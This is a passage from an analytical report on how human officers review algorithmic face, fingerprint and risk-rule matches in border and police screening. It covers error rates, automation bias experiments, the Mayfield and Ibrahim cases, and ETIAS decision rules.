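In a study by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers caught about 91% of the false matches in the lowest threshold band and 79% in the highest, a drop of about one seventh. The share they missed more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%. The researchers report this increase correctly elsewhere in the paper, but in their discussion they mistakenly write that the detection rate "dropped by more than half" at the highest threshold.

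The difference matters to an authority choosing a threshold. A stricter threshold removes most false matches before a reviewer sees them, though it might seem to defeat the purpose of human review if detection really halved. The paper describes the growing difficulty as an unintended consequence of strict security settings and warns of higher risks in law enforcement.

Suppose a system makes ten million comparisons of different people. About 9,000 of them fall in the lowest band and about 90 in the highest. At the measured rates, reviewers would wrongly confirm about 765 matches from the lowest band and about 19 from the highest. An authority chooses a threshold and not a band, however, and its reviewers receive everything above that threshold:

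| Threshold | False matches that reviewers receive | False matches that they confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | about 880 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 115 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 21 |

Each row includes ten pairs that score above the strictest threshold. The volunteers saw no pairs that scored this high, and the table assumes that reviewers would accept 21% of them too. The true share is probably higher, but even if reviewers accepted all ten, the figure in the last row would rise only to 29.

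The stricter threshold protects more travellers. A reviewer is less likely to notice a false match made at one in 100,000, but far fewer travellers are falsely matched at that threshold. The system also misses more true matches, though with good photographs the four algorithms in the study missed no more than about 1% of true pairs at any of the thresholds. They would miss more with old or blurred photographs.

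This calculation keeps the number of comparisons constant, but authorities often tighten a threshold to search more faces. Suppose an airport compares 1,000 travellers with a watchlist of 100 people, using a threshold that gives one false match per 1,000 comparisons. It makes 100,000 comparisons and gets about 100 false matches, of which its reviewers wrongly confirm about nine. If the watchlist grows to 10,000 people and the airport tightens the threshold to one false match per 100,000 comparisons, it again gets about 100 false matches. The reviewers' workload stays the same, but they now wrongly confirm about 21 of the matches because the faces look more alike.

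### Trained examiners and super-recognisers

Some people are much better at this work than the volunteers and the passport officers. Forensic facial examiners compare faces in detail for police investigations and courts, usually after long training. Super-recognisers have an unusual natural ability with faces and may have no training.

A 2018 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and three universities, including UNSW Sydney, tested students and professionals on a difficult set of faces. According to Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018), students had an error rate above 30%, while the professional groups averaged below 10%, and nine of 87 professionals got the maximum score. Skill with fingerprints does not carry over to faces. According to the study's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience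 News' *Man Versus Machine*, fingerprint examiners and students both did worse than facial examiners and super-recognisers.

Experts still do better than non-experts when a computer chooses the lookalikes. The 2015 test with eight-face lists included seven facial examiners from the Australian passport office, who were right on 69% of the lists, compared with 48% for their less specialised colleagues. The examiners overlooked the applicant as often as everyone else did, but they picked a stranger less often, a skill that helps travellers who have been falsely matched. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports 76% for seven super-recognisers on the same test. On face pairs, super-recognisers scored 97%, examiners 90% and students 82%. With so few super-recognisers, their lead over the examiners could be due to chance.

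In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that examiners used all of a seven-point scale, while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. Examiners also agreed more with one another. A supervisor who reads "certain" in a file should therefore check whether an examiner or a super-recogniser wrote it, because a super-recogniser may use the word for a pair that an examiner would call "probable".

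Even the best results include many errors on lists of lookalikes, and it is unclear how much of an examiner's skill a border guard could learn. Good examiners may have been good before their training and stayed in the job because they enjoyed it. Their advantage is also clearest when they have longer to study the images, and a guard with a queue often does not have that time.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

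People have a natural but unreliable ability to compare faces, whereas comparing fingerprints by eye takes special training. Even a trained examiner can be misled when a search returns a close lookalike. The best-documented example is the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to a terrorist attack. This account follows *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General.

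On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. The FBI's computer searched millions of stored prints and returned 20 possible matches, including Mayfield's. An examiner compared the prints and concluded on 19 March that the fingerprint was Mayfield's. A second examiner, who knew about the first examiner's conclusion, confirmed it, and the head of their unit agreed.

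The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. On 13 April it learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed, the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness on 6 May. On 19 May a fourth expert, appointed by the court, also attributed the fingerprint to him. The same day, Spanish police announced that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield left custody after 14 days, and the FBI later apologised to him and his family.

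Fingerprint examiners look for points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Ten points in the print from the bag matched both Mayfield's and Daoud's prints in their positions and in the number of ridges between them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General called this degree of similarity extremely unusual, but explained that the search had made it more likely to turn up. The computer was designed to find the prints most similar to the one from the bag, and because Daoud's were not in the FBI's database, it returned the closest ones from other people.

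The resemblance was not perfect, and more careful work could have prevented the mistake. Some ridges that ended in one man's print split in the other's. After finding ten good points, the examiners began to see further details in blurred parts of the Madrid print because Mayfield's print had those details. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's print at all, which the examiners attributed to a second touch, perhaps by another finger, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap.

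An international panel of experts had suggested that overconfidence in the computer contributed to the error. The Inspector General was not persuaded, because the computer had returned 20 candidates without singling out any, and the same examiner had searched at least seven other prints from the case without declaring a match. If that is right, the examiners made a mistake in their own comparison rather than simply deferring to the computer.

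Mayfield is a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The examiners did not know this when they identified him, but they knew it by the time the Spanish authorities raised doubts. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's background probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider the match, although the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence mattered more.

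We cannot tell from one case how often fingerprint examiners make mistakes, and the Inspector General found no systematic study of how common such close resemblances are. The Madrid print was also a partial one from a crime scene. At a border, officers can scan several whole fingers and repeat a bad scan, which should make a false match much easier to detect. If doubt remains, an ordinary border guard cannot resolve it by looking at the ridges and should send the prints to a specialist.

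### How to make reviewers more accurate

Selecting reviewers by test score is probably the quickest way to improve accuracy. In the 2015 test, individual passport staff scored between 20% and 85%, and in 2014 some scored 100% on tests where others scored below 70%. Because people's scores are fairly stable from one test to the next, an agency could test its existing officers and send difficult faces to the best of them. White and colleagues recommend tests that resemble the job. For a search of a large database, the test should use lookalikes picked by software, as *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) did, because an officer who does well on random strangers may still struggle with close lookalikes.

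Whether training helps depends on what it teaches. The Sydney officers had received general advice to compare a face part by part, but they did no better than students. Other studies, which Edakoth and colleagues cite, found that inexperienced reviewers improved when instructors told them which features to concentrate on. Telling people after each pair whether they were right also helps modestly. An agency cannot tell whether a course has taught officers anything unless it tests them before and after.

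Combining several people's judgements helps when they make different mistakes. The simplest rule is to confirm a match only if two officers both accept it. At the volunteers' rates for the highest band, and if their errors were independent, two reviewers would both accept about 4% of the false pairs instead of 21%, but they would both accept only 45% of the true pairs. An agency can lose fewer true matches by asking each officer for a rating from −3 to +3 and taking the average. If one officer is slightly inclined to accept a match (+1) and another is certain it is wrong (−3), the average is −1, which leans against the match because the second officer was more certain.

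Having more than one officer check a match helps only if they judge separately. After the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first's conclusion. It also recommended that examiners write down what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's. Border agencies could adopt both practices, but neither guarantees independent errors. The court's expert in the Mayfield case did not work for the FBI and still made the same mistake. The Spanish laboratory correctly disagreed with the FBI, but a second opinion helps only if the first examiner reconsiders when it differs.

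According to UNSW Sydney, the 2018 study found that combining a person's judgement with an algorithm's gave the most accurate results. The person and the algorithm judged each pair independently. A border reviewer usually sees only pairs the algorithm has already accepted, so adding the same algorithm's judgement again would contribute little.

A different algorithm might contribute more. Edakoth and colleagues selected nine false pairs for each of their four algorithms, and only three of the 33 distinct pairs appeared in more than one set. This suggests the algorithms tend to confuse different people, although a pair missing from one algorithm's set could still have scored above that algorithm's threshold. An agency could test this on its own stored photographs by running each false match through a second algorithm and counting how many it rejects, and it should also count how many true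 matches would be lost. Before buying either algorithm, the agency could have its own officers review a few hundred of that algorithm's false matches mixed with true ones. Those results would be a much better basis for choosing than three pairs per band.

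## How a match influences the officer who reviews it

The volunteers whom Edakoth and colleagues tested on false matches did not know the algorithm's conclusion, but a border officer does, because she receives a file only after the computer has reported a match. A match is evidence, so it can reasonably influence her answer somewhat. But it can also lead her to accept a traveller as the wanted person when she would have rejected the same images or records on their own. The rules of her office can also make it easier to accept a match than to reject it.

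### Automation bias and reasonable reliance

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes between a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the computer without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach. In the strong form, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the computer anyway.

Suppose a database check matches a passenger called Daniel Costa to a wanted man. The alert links to a photograph of someone about thirty years older than Costa. An officer who confirms the match without opening the photograph shows weak automation bias. If he opens it, notices the age difference and still confirms the match because he assumes the police know something he doesn't, he shows strong automation bias. Displaying the photograph automatically would help only in the weak case.

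Jovchevski and colleagues describe a flight simulator experiment in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down an engine that was not on fire. 75% of these pilots complied, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. These percentages alone do not show how many pilots ignored the instruments and how many read them but trusted the checklist more.

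Neither form covers an officer who had no fair chance to check. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. If an officer has twenty seconds for each match and no photograph on her screen, her mistakes come from how the office set up the job, and a course on automation bias will not prevent them.

Following a computer is often sensible. Suppose an officer judges 80% of face pairs correctly and the software judges 98% correctly. If their errors are independent, the software is right in about 92% of the cases where they disagree. An officer who regularly overruled it would make the results worse. Psychologists call this kind of excessive distrust "algorithm aversion", and it often sets in after people see a system make a mistake.

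However, accuracy over all pairs is the wrong figure for someone who sees only matches. An officer who confirmed every match from the drug-courier rule in the earlier example, because it was "99.9% accurate" for innocent passengers, would be wrong about 98 people in every 100. She needs to know the share of matches that are true, $p$, which she can combine with what she sees in the file:

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times L$$

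Here $q$ is the probability that the match is true after she examines it, and $L$ is how many times as often details like these occur in true matches as in false ones. If one match in six is true, $p/(1-p)$ is 1/5, so she needs an $L$ above 5 for the match to be more likely true than false. If 19 matches in 20 are true, she can reasonably accept a match even when the details count somewhat against it. The same decision can therefore be reasonable in one office and biased in another. Authorities rarely measure $p$, so their officers mostly have to guess how far to rely on the computer.

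### Face pairs labelled "same" or "different"

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much an earlier verdict changes people's judgement of faces. They gave 376 paid volunteers from the American public 12 difficult pairs of unfamiliar faces, printed on paper, with no time limit. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The rest also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed either to a computer or to another human. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

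| What the label said | False pairs accepted | True pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |

The labels clearly changed c. Volunteers demanded less resemblance before they accepted a pair labelled "same", and more before they accepted a pair labelled "different". Their d′ fell slightly for "same" and hardly at all for "different", and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. If labels drew attention away from the faces, as earlier researchers had suggested, d′ should have fallen with both. Telling officers to look more carefully may therefore achieve little, because the volunteers seem to have looked carefully enough and then applied a different standard.

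In the study by Howard and colleagues, the average rating moved by 0.39 of a step on a seven-point scale, and the difference was statistically clear for six of the 12 pairs. The researchers describe the change as a full step, for instance from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person", which is true of the cut-offs near the middle of the scale.

Labels from a human had almost exactly the same effect as labels from a computer. This is surprising because 18% of the volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify a person, compared with only 8% of those asked about computers. Part of what researchers call automation bias may be an ordinary tendency to go along with an existing answer, whether it came from a person or a machine.

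Every match a border reviewer sees carries the equivalent of a "same" label. Among 500 false matches, reviewers would wrongly confirm 95 at the 19% acceptance rate without labels, and 125 at the 25% rate with "same" labels. Those 30 additional errors would do real harm to innocent travellers, but most of the errors would have happened without any label, so the difficulty of comparing strangers' faces is the larger problem.

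An algorithm's decision influences the reviewer more when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues found that it affected people's judgements more when the faces were masked (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, 2022). A blurred watchlist photograph might have a similar effect.

Those labels were worthless by design, but the face recognition systems that officers use are usually right. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, therefore simulated a system that was correct on 92.3% of face pairs and told their 129 online participants, also members of the public, how accurate it was. Each participant saw 78 pairs for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw the system's verdict and could then change their answer.

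Participants' accuracy rose from 65% before they saw the system's verdict to 79% after. They would have reached 92% by always following the system, so overall they relied on it too little. But on the six pairs that the system got wrong, many abandoned a correct answer. Relative to its original level, accuracy on these pairs fell by about 31% when participants had seen the faces for ten seconds, and by about 45% when they had seen them for two or five seconds. The difference between viewing times was not statistically clear, but the experiment included only two such errors per viewing time and could easily have missed a real difference.

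Participants switched to the system's answer far more often when they were unsure of their own. When they had called their first answer a guess, they switched on 30% of the pairs that the system got right and 33% of those it got wrong. When they had answered "definitely", they switched on 6.7% in both cases. These percentages include pairs on which the participant already agreed with the system, so the switching rate was higher among pairs on which they disagreed. Participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer. A border officer usually can, and she might then spot the system's mistake or notice only the features that support the match.

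### The order and scores of candidates

When a search returns a list, the officer also learns which candidate the computer ranked as most similar. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether this affects experts. AFIS is the general name for computer systems that search fingerprint collections. The researchers added test cases to the normal work of 23 qualified fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were in a study. Each examiner compared 160 marks of low or medium quality with lists of 10 or 20 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. The researchers placed the true match at the top of the list, near the top, low down or at the bottom, or left it out.

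The examiners failed to identify 27% of the true matches, and overall a true match's position in the list made no clear difference to that share. But they spent longest on a true match when it came first, and when they worked quickly they were more likely to overlook one further down. A hurried officer may therefore examine the top-ranked candidate properly and only glance at the rest.

The examiners made few false identifications (49, or 12 excluding apparent misclicks), and most involved the first or second candidate. Dror and Wertheim attribute this to the order of the list, partly because some of these errors occurred when the true match was further down. That argument is not conclusive, because the candidates near the top may also have looked most like the mark, and a close lookalike can fool an examiner even if the right print appears later. However, the researchers searched a collection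 of only about 3,000 people, so the lists probably contained few close lookalikes.

In a second experiment with new prints, Dror and Wertheim exaggerated the differences between the computer's scores. This had no clear effect on how many true matches the examiners missed.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 Americans, recruited online, a surveillance picture of a robber and three candidates whom face recognition software had supposedly found. They randomly gave one candidate a confidence score of 98, another 90 and the third 84. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the robber, participants rated the candidate with the highest score 4.2 on average and the one with the lowest 3.2. But when they had to say who the robber was, they picked the three candidates about equally often.

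In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with random biographical details. Participants most often picked the man who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. Most participants did poorly when later tested on what they had read about the candidates, so these results may not apply well to an officer who reads a file closely.

An officer needs to know why a name is on a watchlist to judge whether the entry still makes sense. But if biographical information does affect how people compare faces, showing "suspected terrorist" next to two photographs may make the faces look more alike to her. She should therefore compare the faces before she sees the reason for the listing.

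### Advice that fits a stereotype

An officer affected by automation bias tends to follow the computer's advice whoever the traveller is. An officer who shows selective adherence follows the advice when it fits a stereotype about the traveller's group and questions it when it does not. An officer's overall rejection rate can hide this discrimination. For example, an officer who rejects 60% of the matches he reviews may appear to exercise independent judgement, even if he rejects 90% of the matches for passengers with Danish names and 30% of equally weak matches for passengers with Arabic names.

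Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both patterns in three experiments in the Netherlands (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Participants received the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, together with information that cast doubt on it. They followed the algorithm no more often than the expert in any of the experiments, which is evidence against a particular trust in computers. The first experiment had 605 participants, the second had 904, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

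This fits the finding by Howard and colleagues that labels from humans and computers have the same effect. A wrong match may still influence officials, because an experiment that compares two sources of advice can miss an influence that both share. In border screening, officers also do not receive a human expert's opinion in place of the match.

In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it agreed with a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had used an algorithm in allocating childcare benefits, and as Palmiotto recounts, thousands of families ended up in debt. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the researchers could not repeat the experiment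 with civil servants who had never heard of the scandal.

Selective adherence weakens one of the protections in *Ligue des droits humains*, where the CJEU relied on reviewers to exclude discriminatory results. A risk rule might flag passengers from two ethnic groups equally often, but reviewers might then clear mostly one group, introducing discrimination at the review stage. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (Haitsma, 2023) criticises the Court for overlooking automation bias and the practical difficulty of detecting discrimination.

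### Working rules that favour agreement

Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, used a "streaming" tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green risk levels, with nationality as one of the factors. According to Palmiotto, the level determined how closely an officer examined the application. When the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office answered that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them".

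The way checks are allocated can change decisions even if every officer is unbiased. Suppose 1,000 applications are rated red and 1,000 green, and 100 in each group contain a fault that justifies refusal. Officers give the green applications a quick check, which finds 30 of the faults, and the red ones a long check, which finds 90. They then refuse 3% of the green applications and 9% of the red ones, although the two groups were equally sound. An official who saw those rates might conclude that the colours had predicted risk correctly.

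The colour can also affect how an officer reads the evidence. An officer may see a gap in bank statements as concealment in a "red" file but as an oversight in a "green" one. The UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration had warned that the tool could, in practice, come to be used to decide applications. Refusal rates alone could not show how far this had happened, because a higher rate for red files could reflect real risk, closer checking or the influence of the colour. The Home Office could have separated these causes by giving officers the same files with different colours and equal time. The department promised to review the tool and stopped using it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. The full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

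A rule about paperwork can have a similar effect. The Home Office also uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends cases for action. The campaign group Privacy International reported in 2024 that officials had to write down a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

Requiring officials to give a written reason when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one, can help managers improve the tool. It may also discourage officials from overruling the tool on a whim, which could do harm. But the rule makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. If a written reason takes five minutes and an official handles 40 recommendations a day, rejecting half of them adds an hour and forty minutes to the day's work. Towards the end of a shift, an official might accept a doubtful recommendation just to go home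 on time. The records would also contain no explanation of the accepted recommendations, which are the ones that lead to action against someone.

### Uneven blame

Officers also have to consider what happens to them if they are wrong. If an officer clears a match and the traveller later carries out an attack, investigators will find her name in the log. If she confirms a false match, an innocent traveller may miss a flight or lose a holiday, but he often will not know who confirmed it or why. If he complains, the authority can reply that the officer followed the system.

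A simple calculation shows how strongly this can affect decisions. Let $b_c$ be the blame she expects for clearing a dangerous person, and $b_s$ the blame for stopping an innocent one. If she wants only to minimise blame, she stops the traveller whenever

$$q>\frac{b_s}{b_s+b_c}$$

where $q$ is again her estimate that the match is true. If she expects 20 times as much blame for a wrongly cleared match, she will stop anyone for whom $q$ exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. When one match in six is true, every match starts well above that level. She would clear a traveller only if the details in the file were more than four times as typical of false matches as of true ones.

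Some imbalance is reasonable because a bombing does far more harm than a missed flight. A 5% probability can justify a five-minute conversation at the border, but hardly a refusal of entry. However, officers barely consider the harm to innocent travellers, so they have little reason to choose the milder measure or spend another ten minutes on the file. PNR units reject most of the matches their computers report, so fear of blame does not overwhelm every reviewer. But these units usually decide whether to pass information to another authority. The incentive to accept a match may be stronger for an officer who would have to let the person through after rejecting it.

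Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London Metropolitan Police's early trials of live face recognition, in which cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist (*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, 2019). Of the 42 matches they analysed, officers judged 26 credible. Officers lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of them were the wrong person.

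These officers dismissed 16 of the 42 matches. At most 34 matches were false, and the officers accepted at least 14 of those, or at least 41%. The untrained volunteers whom Edakoth and colleagues tested accepted about 21% of even the most similar false pairs. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers had good photographs and unlimited time, while the officers had to act before the person disappeared. The figures also don't show how many of the 14 mistakes the officers would have made without the computer's alert.

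Fussey and Murray described a presumption in favour of intervening. A stop would show whether the match was right, and an officer who let the person go would lose that chance. The police could argue that the stop was itself part of the review, since asking for identification is a better test than comparing two pictures. For an arrest warrant, that is a good argument if the stop is short and polite. But relying on the stop shifts the burden of a doubtful match from the officer to the passer-by, and gives the officer less reason to compare the pictures carefully.

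An authority could make the blame more even by auditing wrongly confirmed matches as seriously as wrongly cleared ones, and by protecting officers who cleared a match after a proper check. It would need a record of what each officer checked so that the protection didn't also cover careless officers.

### Changes to the order and design of review

Warning officers about automation bias is unlikely to be enough. In the experiments behind *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, participants followed the labels on the screen even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels, Hua and colleagues report. The AI Act's duty to make reviewers aware of the bias also falls only on the companies that provide the systems, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out, although the authority that employs the reviewers controls much of what causes it. That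 authority could change the review itself:

| Change | Fault it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Officers record a judgement before they see the computer's verdict | The verdict changes how much resemblance they demand | Files without a match have to go into the queue |
| The screen hides scores and shuffles candidates | Officers favour the computer's first choice | Officers lose useful evidence |
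| The reason for an alert appears after the identity check | An accusation makes two people look more alike | Each file takes two steps |
| Officers give reasons for both outcomes | Accepting a match takes less work than rejecting it | A few minutes for each accepted match |
| A second officer reviews without knowing the first result | Officers defer to colleagues | More staff |

The best evidence for having officers record their own judgement before seeing the system's result comes from Ujué Agudo and colleagues (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024). In two experiments, participants judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from what they believed was an AI system. When the system was wrong, they were less accurate, particularly if they saw its answer before giving their own. The order could plausibly matter in face comparison too, although that is a different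 task from judging guilt.

Officers who answer before seeing the computer's result can still be swayed by it. In an experiment by Hua and colleagues, all the participants answered first, and many still gave up a correct answer when the system contradicted them. Because everyone followed the same order, the experiment cannot show whether answering first helped. To avoid losing correct answers, an authority should keep the first answer on file even if the officer changes it, and send disagreements between that answer and the computer's to a specialist. The first answer should not automatically prevail, because an unaided officer may be much less accurate than the software.

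In border screening, hiding the word "match" from officers conceals nothing if every file in the queue contains a match. The unit would have to mix in pairs that the computer had not matched, which could also serve as planted test cases. If these made up a third of the queue, a unit with 600 matches would have to review 900 files. The added pairs would have to look fairly similar, or officers would quickly learn to recognise them.

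For a risk-rule match, an ETIAS officer could first assess Elena Marković's application without knowing which rule had flagged it. The officer would then have to review it again knowing the rule, because she needs it to know what to check. The first assessment would at least show whether the officer had noticed anything suspicious before learning the rule.

Stewart and Kukucka report that some fingerprint examiners already advocate removing scores and shuffling the candidates. The evidence for shuffling is somewhat better. In Dror and Wertheim's study, a print's position in the list affected how long examiners looked at it and which matches they missed when they hurried. Scores changed how similar faces seemed to Stewart and Kukucka's participants but not whom they picked. A real score also contains information, unlike the random scores in that experiment. The screen could show the score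 and the reason for a watchlist entry after the officer has recorded her comparison. An unexpectedly low score might then make her look again.

Requiring reasons for both outcomes would take little staff time. The German PNR unit passed on about 100,000 cases in 2025, and two extra minutes to explain each one would add up to about 3,350 hours a year, or roughly two full-time posts. However, an officer can write "faces match" without having looked properly. A form that asks for two features that agree and one that differs would be harder to complete from habit, and the Canadian border agency's files suggest that officers record more when a form asks for specific information. Such a form mainly helps against weak automation bias, because it makes the officer look at the evidence, but an officer who trusts the computer over her own eyes can fill it in and still confirm the match.

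A second officer who knows that a colleague has accepted a match is in the same position as the volunteers who saw a label from another human. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, a recent article, reports that researchers have tested blind verification as a way to reduce such errors. The Inspector General recommended this method after the Mayfield case. At the rates measured by Howard and colleagues, a first officer who sees the computer's match wrongly accepts 125 of 500 false matches. A second officer who knows the first officer's result accepts about 31 of those, and one who knows no earlier results accepts about 24, if their errors are independent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a second check. Blind verification probably matters more in real offices, where the first reviewer may be a superior, than it did with an anonymous label.

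If both officers have to accept a match, they will also miss more true matches, as in the earlier calculation for two reviewers. An authority could limit the loss by sending disagreements to a specialist instead of dismissing them. It would also have to send the second officer some files that the first had rejected, because if she received only accepted ones, she would know the first officer's decision before she opened the file.

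## How matches steer national decisions and lead to further harm

After an officer accepts a match, a national authority usually still has to decide what happens to the traveller. Some legal scholars argue that automated matches are powerful in "nudging" those authorities towards a particular decision, and that further rights violations may follow.

A match should influence a decision when it provides real evidence. Critics complain that matches lead authorities to go further than the evidence warrants. This can happen because the match determines whose file they search, it comes with an alarming label, one authority treats another's confirmed match as new evidence, or the law requires them to refuse.

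### Searches, labels and inherited matches

If an ETIAS applicant had no match, no officer would look for a reason to refuse them, whereas a flagged applicant's file would go to staff who can ask questions. Most people's travel plans contain something that looks odd on inspection, such as a hotel booking that ends two days before the return flight, but officers would find these oddities only in the files they opened. In Verfassungsblog's *Frontex and ‘Algorithmic Discretion’ (Part II)* (2022), Musco Eklund concludes that manual processing is "no panacea", pointing out that an applicant sees only the National Unit's refusal, although the risk rules had already determined which applications an officer would examine.

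Flagging one group more than another can also produce refusal figures that seem to justify the flagging. The ETIAS regulation lets the Commission identify risks from abnormal rates of refusal in a particular group. Suppose 10,000 people apply from each of two cities, and officers would refuse 3% of each group if they searched every file. If a rule flags 1,000 applicants from the first city for review and none from the second, officers will refuse about 30 people from the first and nobody from the second. Those figures would support keeping the rule, although the two groups are equally risky. Overstay rates are a safer basis because the EES records the exits of all the visitors it covers, flagged or not.

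A label such as "security risk" carries the authority of the agency that issued it. A National Unit in a small country may reasonably suppose that Europol knows more about organised crime than its own staff. But the same label can come from a Frontex risk rule, in which case it shows only that Elena Marković resembles other people. An authority that gives this label as much weight as a Europol warning is relying on knowledge that Frontex does not have.

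An authority may rely on a match that another authority has passed on. The PNR Directive requires Passenger Information Units to send relevant matches to their counterparts in other member states. The receiving unit learns that someone in the sending unit has accepted the match, which looks like independent support even if nobody has checked anything new.

ETIAS would also keep its own records of refused applications for up to five years and compare new applications with them. If a National Unit refused Elena because of a risk rule, her next application would match the record of that refusal, and if the rule still applied, her file would seem to contain two reasons for concern. The regulation forbids automatic refusal based on an earlier one, but an officer could still count the same evidence twice. Suppose 5% of applicants pose a risk and meeting the rule multiplies the odds by four. The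 probability that Elena poses a risk is then about 17%, but an officer who treated the earlier refusal as separate evidence of equal strength would put it at about 46%.

American agencies can share information in the same way. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports from court records in Maine that data about people held by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants inside the country, can be used in screening by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). A border officer may then see an ordinary record match, with nothing to show how weak the original grounds were.

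### Matches and opinions that bind a state in ETIAS

Article 26 of the ETIAS regulation leaves most decisions to the National Unit of the responsible state. If only one state supplied the data behind a match, that state normally decides the application, which should limit how often officers rely on records they cannot explain. If several states supplied data, the responsible state consults the others under Article 28, and Article 29 provides for a similar consultation of Europol.

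| What the National Unit has in front of it | Does it have to refuse? | How the applicant could still travel |
|---|---|---|
| A correct match with an alert for an invalid passport or an entry ban | Yes | Only with a limited authorisation |
| Any other correct match | No | The unit assesses the risk and records why it authorises the trip |
| A negative opinion from another member state | Yes | Only with a limited authorisation |
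| A negative opinion from Europol | No | The unit justifies its departure from the opinion in the file |
| No reply from a state or Europol within 60 hours | No | The silence counts as a positive opinion |

Suppose Elena's application matches a German record from 2026 and an Italian one from 2023. Germany would be responsible because its record is newer, and Italy would have 60 hours to give a reasoned opinion. If Italy objected, Germany would have to refuse the application, even if its own officer found the Italian reasons weak. The refusal would look like a German decision, but it would rest on the judgment of an Italian officer who might have spent ten minutes on the case.

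A good argument for this veto is that people can normally travel between Schengen states without border checks, so Germany would in practice be admitting Elena to Italy too. The Italian unit also gives reasons for its veto, which a match alone does not provide. However, the officer with the whole file cannot act on his own assessment, even if it is better. He can only try to persuade the Italian unit to change its mind.

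Europol's opinion is advisory. A state that rejects it must explain why, but Article 26 also requires a recorded justification for every decision to issue or refuse, so the burden is less one-sided than if officials had to give reasons only when they disagreed. An officer may still hesitate to reject a Europol warning under her own name. The rule on silence instead favors approval, because a consulted office that does not respond has in effect approved the application.

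The limited authorisation mentioned in the table is an exception in Article 44. A state that Elena wants to visit could let her in despite a refusal, for humanitarian reasons, in the national interest or because of international obligations. The authorisation would cover only that state's territory, and the alert or opinion would still be in place for her next application.

### Rahinah Ibrahim's watchlist entry

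Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, ended up on the American no-fly list because an FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, misunderstood the instructions on a form in November 2004 and ticked the boxes the opposite way round. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco described the consequences in his 2014 findings.

On 2 January 2005, Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to Malaysia via Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the list, and police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials then told her that her name was no longer on the list, and she flew home the next day. In March, she tried to return to Stanford but could not board her flight.

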